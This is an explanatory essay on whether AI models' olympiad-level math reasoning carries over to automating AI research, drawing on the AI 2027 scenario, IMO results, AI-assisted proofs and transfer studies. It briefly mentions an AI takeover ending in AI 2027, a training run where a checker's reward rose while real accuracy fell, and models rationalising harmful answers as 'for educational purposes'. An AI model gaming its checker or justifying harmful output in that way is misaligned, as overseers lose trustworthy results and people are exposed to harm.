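# Whether olympiad-level reasoning transfers to automating AI research

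## What AI 2027 expects of an AI researcher, and the argument from olympiad mathematics

AI research means making better AI systems by devising changes to how they learn, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems already do part of this work, and some forecasters expect them to do all of it soon. Progress in mathematics can seem to support that forecast. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

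Contest problems and research both require long chains of correct reasoning. But an olympiad problem is precisely posed and has a known solution, while a researcher often has to find the question first and may wait weeks to learn whether it was a good one. So the medal is evidence of olympiad-level reasoning, the ability to solve new contest problems that take the best students one to several hours, but it doesn't show how much that ability transfers to other tasks. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results from training or skill on another.

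### The scenario and its two milestones

*AI 2027* gives a detailed picture of automated AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research, to outpace its American rivals and China. It trains a series of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps, and each one helps build the next.

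Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems very fast, but it is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. By March 2027 Agent-3 codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The company keeps its human engineers partly for their research taste. This is the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the time and computing power, and of interpreting the results. It is harder to train than coding because feedback takes longer and data are scarcer. OpenBrain then uses Agent-3 to build training exercises for the missing skills, and by September each copy of Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. An AI far better than people at every cognitive task follows in December. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which AI takes over and kills almost everyone and a more hopeful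 one in which the company slows down.

AI 2027 measures AI's contribution with an AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At 1.5x, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run. It covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates produce about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power and continues at its usual pace, so a 10x multiplier speeds up overall progress by only about 5x.

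| Date in the story | State of OpenBrain's AIs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates routine coding | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at engineering experiments, but only a 25th-percentile company scientist at research taste | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research, with high-level human feedback | 10x |
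| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25x |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about 50 times human thinking speed | 50x |

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

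*Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), gives the exact definitions. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than an AI company's top coder. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human researcher it employs, each working at that speed, using 5% of its computing budget. Coding here includes implementing an experiment but not devising or prioritizing it. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for speed and number of copies, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Both must also cover the specialities of other top people. In the scenario, the coder arrives in March 2027 and the researcher in August. The supplement gives them multipliers of 5x and 25x, though the scenario uses 4x for March.

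Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding speeds up about a hundredfold, counting the extra copies and their higher quality, but they estimate that AI research as a whole speeds up only 5x because the rest of the research cycle hardly changes. Experiments still need time on a limited stock of chips, and people still have to discuss the results and pick the next experiment. The company gains by using its chips better. It can put all of them on its most valuable project for a while (a speedup of 1.5 to 3 times, they guess), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), lose fewer runs to bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5). Near-identical copies share blind spots, which may reduce the speedup a little (0.8 to 1). Combined, these guesses give 5.8x, which the two lower to 5x.

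The 25x multiplier is based mostly on small surveys. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers with a thirtieth of their usual computing power would work at about 22% of their usual pace. By that estimate, researchers sped up thirtyfold on the same chips would make progress about 7 times faster. Corrections for more copies, higher quality and lost diversity bring the figure to 26x. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried extending the factor-by-factor method behind the coder's 5x, but they rejected the result, 417x, as too high. That is a good reason to treat both multipliers as uncertain, and they list it as a limitation.

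The AI Futures Project has since changed what it means by a superhuman AI researcher. Its December 2025 model dropped the requirements for thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers, and separated research taste from coding. The AI now had only to match the productivity of the project's best researchers and be able to take over all the coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the project's November 2026 forecast, places the milestone roughly at the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AIs than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. It forecasts that this will probably happen in 2027, the same year as in the scenario, but the milestone no longer requires thirtyfold speed. The new definition also seems more tolerant of uneven ability, because an AI with a weak spot could meet it if its strengths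 made up for the weakness, whereas the 2025 definition required the AI to do the whole job.

### Reasoning models, verifiable rewards and agents

The systems with the gold-medal scores were reasoning models. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an ordinary one starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which uses more computing power per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose coffee. But long chains of thought can go off track or repeat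 themselves.

Developers build such models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers then teaches it to respond to a request instead of continuing it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages, points out that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids this limit by grading the model's own attempts. The model tries a task, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

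One training step shows how. In the notation of *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks automatically, the model produces several answers *a*ᵢ to a question and a verifier *V* gives each a reward *r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In Verma's example the model answers one mathematics question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The method he uses for nearly all his runs, group relative policy optimization, turns each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here both are 0.5:

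- right answers: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- wrong answers: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

The update then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the two right answers somewhat more probable and those in the two wrong answers less probable, with a cap on the size of the change. Training repeats this over a great many questions.

Nobody has shown the model how to solve the problem, so it may find a method that no example contained. But it has to succeed sometimes, because if all four answers score 0, or all four score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Verma's first run earned zero reward for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. His later measurements suggest that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. The share it solved at the first attempt rose by about two percentage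 points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Verma worked with small models on a few chips, however, so his results are weak evidence of what the largest developers get from the method.

The other weak point is the checker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparing final answers is unreliable even in mathematics, because a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in an unexpected form. Worse, a checker can reward the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

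An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries the action out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. This software, which developers call scaffolding, gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to run code on. An AI that does research on its own has to work in something like this way, because it must run experiments and respond to the results.

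Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that when the project began in 2024, Kokotajlo also saw long-horizon agency as the main gap and thought AIs were already very good at most other things. Lifland uses the term to mean making progress over very many steps: noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking a problem down, and telling whether an approach is working and switching if it isn't. Developers had not yet trained models much on this, and Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough.

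### The argument in four premises

*AI 2027* reaches its automated researcher by way of coding. Its authors extrapolate the time horizon of agents, roughly the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent can finish, and then ask how soon the remaining research skills would follow. The argument from olympiad mathematics has a different starting point:

1. Models reason at olympiad level.
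2. That skill, or the method that produced it, carries over to other work.
3. AI research consists mostly of work it carries over to.
4. What is left over does not hold back the whole.

If all four premises hold, the gold-medal scores are a sign that AI systems can soon automate AI research. The argument depends on all four, and the evidence relevant to each is quite different.

The evidence for olympiad-level reasoning is contest results. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the problems were new to the models, what help the models had, and who graded the answers. If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may simply reproduce a memorized answer, which is a known problem with many AI benchmarks.

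The premise about carrying over holds if either the skill or the training method transfers. If the skill transfers, a model trained only on mathematics should improve at other things, which experimenters can test directly. If the method transfers, mathematics is just where it worked first, and the question is whether developers can build reliable checkers for other work. *AI 2027* relies on the method transferring. In its scenario, OpenBrain's models become good enough in early 2027 at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, that a kind of training long limited to mathematics and code spreads to many other tasks.

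Kokotajlo and Lifland did not expect skill transfer alone to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the first such coder would already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one, with transfer as one possible reason. They gave a 55% chance that the missing skills would require new training exercises, and a 30% chance that they would require new science, for example because a test can show whether code works but no comparable test shows whether research contributes to its field. In those last two cases, they estimated that humans alone would need about four years to get from the coder to the researcher. In their forecast, it takes only months because the AIs speed up the work.

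Whether AI research consists mostly of suitable work depends on what researchers do all day, and on how well agents and AI-assisted programmers do the same things under realistic conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the job into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation looks much more like a contest problem than selection does, since someone has already set the task and the code either runs or fails. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put the part due to experiment selection at 3.25 times. Eight friends are a very small sample, but if these estimates are roughly right, experiment selection accounts for much of the value of research while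 taking up a fairly small part of the working week.

The last premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A 100-day project then takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster, and speeding up the 80% even more could not make the project more than 5 times faster. This assumes that research is done the same way as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to change, with smaller and more careful experiments that need less of whatever is scarce, and they think that even a fivefold speedup would bring the missing skills within months. The measured pace of research at companies that already hand much of their work to AI can settle this, but a model's test scores cannot.

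## What an olympiad gold medal shows

The first premise of the argument, that models reason at olympiad level, now has strong support. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants work on six problems in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions over two days, and write a full proof for each. A complete proof earns 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35, exactly the cutoff for gold that year. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

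### The two gold-medal scores of 2025

Google DeepMind's result has official backing that OpenAI's lacks. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the olympiad's own coordinators graded Gemini's proofs by the criteria they use for students. The coordinators confirmed the answers but did not examine the system that produced them. In the announcement that opens the forum discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that three former IMO medalists graded each of its proofs independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement.

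Both companies published their proofs, so outsiders could check them, but the working conditions are harder to verify. According to Wei, OpenAI's model had the same time limits as the students, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Gemini also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit, but Google DeepMind had given it a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on approaching IMO problems. Even a small hint can matter, and a participant in another forum discussion, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, would count it as cheating if the prompt for Problem 4 merely contained the number 6. General tips help much less than that, so they probably don't explain the score.

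Memorization doesn't explain it either, because the problems were new. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on contest problems as soon as they come out, found strong signs that models had already seen the problems from an older contest, AIME 2024. On the 2025 olympiad, the top models it tested scored slightly under 40%, or fewer than 17 points. The Decoder (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and OpenAI's o3 all fell short of a bronze medal. The gold-medal systems were therefore well ahead of anything the public could use at the time.

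The two companies describe their methods differently. Luong and Lockhart credit "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them, and reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Wei wrote that OpenAI had relied on general-purpose reinforcement learning and on using more computing power when answering. His colleague Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder. If that is accurate, OpenAI's result is better evidence for transfer, because a method that wasn't tailored to mathematics is more likely to work elsewhere.

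Wei went further, arguing that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, so progress on them required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. This would matter a great deal for AI research, where such rewards are scarce. But a participant in the forum discussion objected that proofs are a poor example of hard-to-verify work, because anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a program check it. Training might have taught the model something like an internal proof checker, which would be of little use for work with no exact standard of correctness. Another participant replied that "hard to verify" is relative. A program can instantly compare a number with the known answer, whereas an expert might need hours to check a long proof.

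The reply seems right about what OpenAI meant, but it also limits the claim. OpenAI may have extended its training to tasks that experts can judge reliably within hours, which are very different from questions that experts still disagree on after years. The medal doesn't show how general the method is, because a method that relied on checkable proofs could have earned the same 35 points.

### From silver to a perfect score

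A year earlier, Google DeepMind had needed two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to solve four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad. They earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then ran for two to three days, while the students had nine hours in total.

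A formal language has a large advantage for training because an automatic check rejects a wrong proof, however persuasive it looks. But it works only for questions that can be stated formally, and few of the questions that come up in daily work at an AI company can be. The 2025 models worked without this check, in the natural language people use to plan experiments and discuss results. That makes their scores more relevant to AI research than the silver medal was, even apart from the extra 7 points.

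By July 2026 the contest had become too easy for the best models. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each reported a perfect score of 42, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse story published by GMA Network. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and the organizers graded the answers. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42.

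Anthropic ran its own test, in which Claude Opus 5, working without tools, wrote four independent proofs for each of the six problems. A panel of three AI models judged the proofs, counting one as correct only if all three agreed, and accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each one full marks. At least one attempt hit the limit on output length, and Anthropic reran it at a lower effort setting. Even so, 24 accepted proofs out of 24 are less likely to be luck than a single perfect paper, and they suggest that the model solves problems of this kind reliably.

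Gold-medal scores have also become cheap to achieve. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), from the coding-agent company Cline, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 points on the 2026 problems, one above the gold cutoff. But the 12 cents covers only the best run, and Cline combined the best score on each problem from several attempts, which AI models graded. The model fully solved three problems and got its other 9 points from partial credit. A "gold medal" can therefore mean anything from three complete proofs, picked from several attempts, to solving all six problems four times.

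### An olympiad problem and a research decision

Problem 6 of 2025, which neither model solved, is a good example of what the contest tests. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size, but they must follow the grid lines and not overlap. One simple arrangement leaves a diagonal uncovered and fills each row with a strip on either side of the gap. This takes 4,048 tiles, while the smallest possible number is 2,112.

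A 4 by 4 grid shows how to improve on the diagonal, which needs 6 tiles at that size. A pinwheel needs only 5. Here each letter marks one tile and each dot an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Solving the problem requires finding a good arrangement and proving that no arrangement does better. Of 630 students, 569 scored zero on it and six solved it completely, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

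Suppose a team at an AI company has ten ideas for improving how its models learn, and enough computing power to try only one at full scale. It can test all ten on small models first, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Choosing which idea to try is also a difficult problem, but it has almost none of the features that make the tiling problem suitable for a contest.

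| Feature | The tiling problem | Choosing one of ten experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Precisely posed | The statement fixes what counts as an answer | The team must first decide what "better" means: fewer errors, lower running costs or more skill at some later task |
| Known to be solvable | The organizers had a proof before the contest | Perhaps none of the ten ideas works |
| Self-contained | Everything needed is in the statement and in school-level mathematics | The choice depends on earlier runs, existing code and the company's plans |
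| Hours long | Students get four and a half hours for three problems | The choice may take an afternoon, but the result takes weeks |
| Checkable | A grader can tell whether the proof is complete | The run shows whether the chosen idea worked, but not whether another would have worked better |
| Free of side effects | A failed attempt costs only time | A failed run uses up computing power that other projects needed |

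The last two differences matter most for training, which needs many scored attempts at many questions. A model can try the tiling problem thousands of times with little computing power. To find the best answer to just one question of the second kind, the company would have to run all ten experiments at full scale, which takes ten times the computing power it had, and training would need many such questions.

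A developer could partly get around this by training a model to choose among experiments on very small models, where running all ten takes hours and costs little. But skill at choosing small experiments may not transfer to full-scale ones. The medal is better evidence about a model's ability to code the chosen experiment, since tests can quickly check much of that work, than about its ability to choose well, which takes research taste.

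### From contests to open problems

The objection that someone already knew the answers to contest problems became much weaker in 2026. The ArXivMath benchmark is closer to research than an olympiad is, because its questions come from the abstracts of recent papers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 90.8% of the 49 questions from June 2026 without tools. But the answers were already in the papers, and each question has a single final answer. A problem that nobody has solved is a better test.

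In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which built on a research program that two other mathematicians had started. Buckmaster held back one further result because the Lean check had not finished. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's in November.

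On the same day, November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. It states that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, this function equals zero only where *s* has real part 1/2. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and under the hypothesis the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

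Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no ordinary paper. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, recounts. No human could have refereed that in a reasonable time. Yet the checking took about a day. The statement that certified the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four things that had to hold:

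1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted this version as part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

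Only the first of these takes human judgment, which people had exercised before the proof existed, and the rest is computation. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged most of his checks as complete within hours of the announcement, and one independent checker processed the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Unlike a contest problem, this one had no time limit, and nobody knew whether a proof existed. It was also less self-contained, since a solver might need any part of mathematics and might have to invent new parts. But its statement was exact, a proof checker could reject wrong proofs, and a solver could fail any number of times without doing damage. Research mathematics therefore falls between the two columns of the table above, and matches the contest column in the rows that matter most for training.

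People also did some of the work. Mathematicians had posed both problems long before, so the results are little evidence of whether AI can find questions worth asking. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search. He began in a simpler setting, then moved to another that might let him combine two ideas, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. An expert with good judgment working with a very strong problem solver is a plausible model for AI research in the near future, but this is still some way from automating the researcher.

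AI research may be easier than mathematics in one respect, because a company could profit from a training method that nobody understood if it reliably produced better models. Mathematicians, by contrast, want to know why a theorem is true, so a proof that nobody can read leaves them unsatisfied.

### How forecasters read the medal

Some forecasters had expected the gold medal, but others, including Wei, had not. In 2021 his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a set of much easier contest problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. A prediction market cited in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* had at one point put the chance of a gold-medal score in 2025 at about 85%, but the figure had dropped to around 40% shortly before the announcement.

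Others had thought the result likely but expected it to show little. The forecaster Greg Burnham had given a 70% chance that AlphaProof, the formal system, would win gold, mostly in cases where the contest had few hard combinatorics problems. He wrote that such a win wouldn't change his view of current capabilities much. The problems did turn out to be favorable. By one difficulty rating that participants in the discussion cited, it was the first contest in 20 years with five problems of at most moderate difficulty. But the successful models were general reasoning models working in ordinary language, which was more surprising than the outcome Burnham had described.

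The participants disagreed about how much the gold medal should change anyone's expectations. One called the result obvious in advance, arguing that olympiad problems are challenging but can be solved with routine techniques, and that the date on which AI solves them depends mainly on how hard developers try. Others answered that success as early as July 2025 was evidence of faster progress. The sceptic's argument was reasonable for the medal, but it doesn't extend to the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Every known technique had failed on that problem for 167 years, and the communities that verified the proof expect it to contain new ideas.

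One forecast from that month has held up well. An expert quoted by Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, thought AI was less than a year from being useful on unsolved research problems. Cline, writing about the 2026 olympiad a year later, mentions that models had solved many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September.

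The medal was weaker evidence for the forecast in *AI 2027* than for forecasts about mathematics, because a contest problem tests little of the long-horizon agency that Kokotajlo had seen as the main gap. Wei estimated that top humans need about 0.1 minutes for a problem from GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 for AIME and 100 for the IMO. Two more tenfold increases would reach 10,000 minutes, roughly a month of full-time work, which is closer to the length of a research project. But a month-long project also involves setbacks, other people and a changing goal, so even a problem that took a month would not test the same thing.

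Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew a stronger conclusion from the Riemann proof. He pointed out that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. In an argument quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that with earlier results, one could ask whether AI was solving just the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI".

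His point about selection is good, but the inference to AI research is less secure, because "anything you can definitely test" includes tests that need very different amounts of time and computing power. A checker went through all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in less than half an hour and gave a clear result. Comparing two ways of training a large model can take weeks and a substantial share of a company's chips, and the result may not hold for the next, larger model. How far the methods carry over therefore depends on how much of AI research developers can turn into trustworthy tests that take little time and computing power.

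## Whether training on mathematics improves other skills

The premise that olympiad ability carries over can hold in two ways. One is skill transfer, where getting better at mathematics itself makes a model better at other things. The other is method transfer, where the same kind of training works for other skills. Shared progress can be mistaken for transfer, because scores in mathematics and coding may rise together simply because newer models are larger and better trained in everything.

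If training a model on olympiad problems also makes it better at fixing software bugs, that is skill transfer. In method transfer, a company can reuse its training algorithm but has to build thousands of bug-fixing exercises. A company that knows only that this year's model beats last year's at both tasks has no evidence of either kind of transfer.

Strong skill transfer would mean that progress in mathematics brings the ability to do AI research with little extra training, but developers would have to train each missing skill separately if only the methods transfer. Seeing mathematics and other skills improve together is weak evidence about research skills that nobody has yet trained or measured.

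### Training on nothing but mathematics

The cleanest way to look for skill transfer is to train a model only on mathematics and test it on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and also tested more than 20 reasoning models released by others. The models they list have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used four benchmarks in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exam questions) and non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage).

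Their Transferability Index compares a model's gains outside mathematics with its gains in mathematics. For each group of benchmarks, they first average the relative gains over the model's original version:

ΔR = average of (new score − old score) / old score

The index for a group is then

TI = 100% × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of zero means nothing carried over, and 100% means the relative gain was as large as in mathematics. A negative index means the model got worse.

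The training method made a large difference. Of the 15 released models that Huan and colleagues list, nine had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, and all nine had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks. The other six had learned by reinforcement learning, and five of them had a positive index on those tasks. Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains, but this is true mainly of non-reasoning tasks. On other reasoning tasks, which are closer to AI research, 14 of the 15 models had a positive index.

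The released models also differ in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another imitated the reasoning of a larger model, using only solutions that had reached the right answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

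| Benchmark | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

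Reinforcement learning improved the model's relative score by an average of 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% on the non-reasoning tasks, so its index for those tasks is 51.6 / 175.9, or 29.3%. The index for imitation is −41.2%.

The index averages relative gains, however, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. Almost nine-tenths of the 51.6% comes from CoQA, and without it the index falls below 5%. The planning benchmark similarly dominates the index for other reasoning. Huan and colleagues report 79.6% for reinforcement learning, but without planning the scores give about 15%, compared with roughly zero for imitation. A third copy, which imitated short answers and gained little in mathematics, also jumped to 69.3% on planning, so the original model may simply have been bad at giving its answers in the expected form.

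The individual scores are therefore more informative than the index. Coding is probably the most relevant to AI research, and the model's coding score rose by 10.9 percentage points under reinforcement learning, although the model had trained on no coding problems. That is real skill transfer, but it is much smaller than the model's 42.7-point gain on AIME 2024.

Huan and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which reduces a large set of numbers to the few directions in which they vary most, to measure how far training had shifted each model's internal activity. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. On non-reasoning tasks, however, the shifts were 36.9 and 38.2, which are too close for this measure to explain why imitation did so much more damage there.

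When asked to write a resignation email, the imitation-trained model ranked 158 tokens differently from the original model, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model trained with reinforcement learning ranked only 14 differently. Imitation seems to have carried habits from solving mathematical problems into a task where they weren't useful. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which may be why it changed the model less.

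### A habit of longer reasoning

Some of what transfers is a way of working rather than mathematics itself. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching a model mathematics. The starting models and some of the benchmarks differ, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

| Training | Results outside mathematics |
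|---|---|
| More pre-training on mathematical text | One model gained on six of eight reasoning benchmarks, another on four |
| Fine-tuning on science and engineering questions | Gains on four of eight, losses on three |
| Fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions | Two models, each with losses on six of eight |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions that include self-checking | One model, LIMO, gained on all six benchmarks, by up to 18.1 points |
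| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | Mostly gains, with one large loss, in coding |

LIMO trained on only 817 examples, all mathematical. That is far too few to teach it much about logic puzzles, yet its score on them rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. Its answers also grew longer, from about 414 tokens to about 2,300 on one logic benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the length mattered by having another AI model write much shorter solutions to the training questions of a similar model, s1.1, most of which were mathematical. A model trained on the short solutions scored lower than it had before the training on five of the six benchmarks. Its score on the logic benchmark fell from 65.4% to 59.6%, while that of s1.1 had risen to 73.9%. Both models trained on the same questions, so the difference must come from how the solutions were written. Long solutions teach a model to check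 its steps and try another approach, which is useful in many fields.

Reinforcement learning gave more mixed results. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 79.8% to 91.4% on a coding benchmark, but its score on graduate-level science didn't change. A smaller model, which had some fine-tuning first, rose from 44.4% to 65.2% on science but fell from 64.0% to 50.6% on coding. Training on mathematics can evidently make a model worse at programming, even with reinforcement learning, which usually transfers better.

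Imitation may also be less harmful than Huan and colleagues found, because they stopped training after only one and a half passes through the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on long mathematical solutions for eight passes. After one pass they saw the usual pattern, in which mathematics scores rose a lot and other scores rose or fell slightly. With more training, most of the other scores recovered and then rose above their starting level. Coding went from 37.5% to 55.1%, and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%.

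Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a simple game of combining numbers to reach a target. Its coding score rose by 6.3 points and its science score by 8.9. Countdown contains almost no advanced mathematics, so this again suggests that the model had picked up general habits such as backtracking. But after training on long solutions, models also gave harmful answers more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes".

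### Thinking and acting

In all of these tests, as in an olympiad, the model receives a complete question and gives one answer. An agent has to act many times and respond to the results. In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied whether mathematical reasoning helps agents do this, using 8-billion-parameter models and SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that an agent has to fix.

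| Model | Problems fixed | Actions per problem | Reasoning tokens per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for mathematical reasoning | 0.2% | 9 | 1,801 |
| Trained as a coding agent | 44.0% | 175 | 253 |
| Trained on both together | 41.1% | 150 | 347 |
| Agent with reasoning merged in by M2A | 51.2% | 178 | 327 |

The model trained on mathematics reasoned at great length but took hardly any actions. Its score of 0.2% shows that mathematics didn't teach it to work as an agent, not that its reasoning was useless. A model trained on both mathematics and agent data reasoned for longer at each step, acted less often and fixed fewer problems than one trained on agent data alone.

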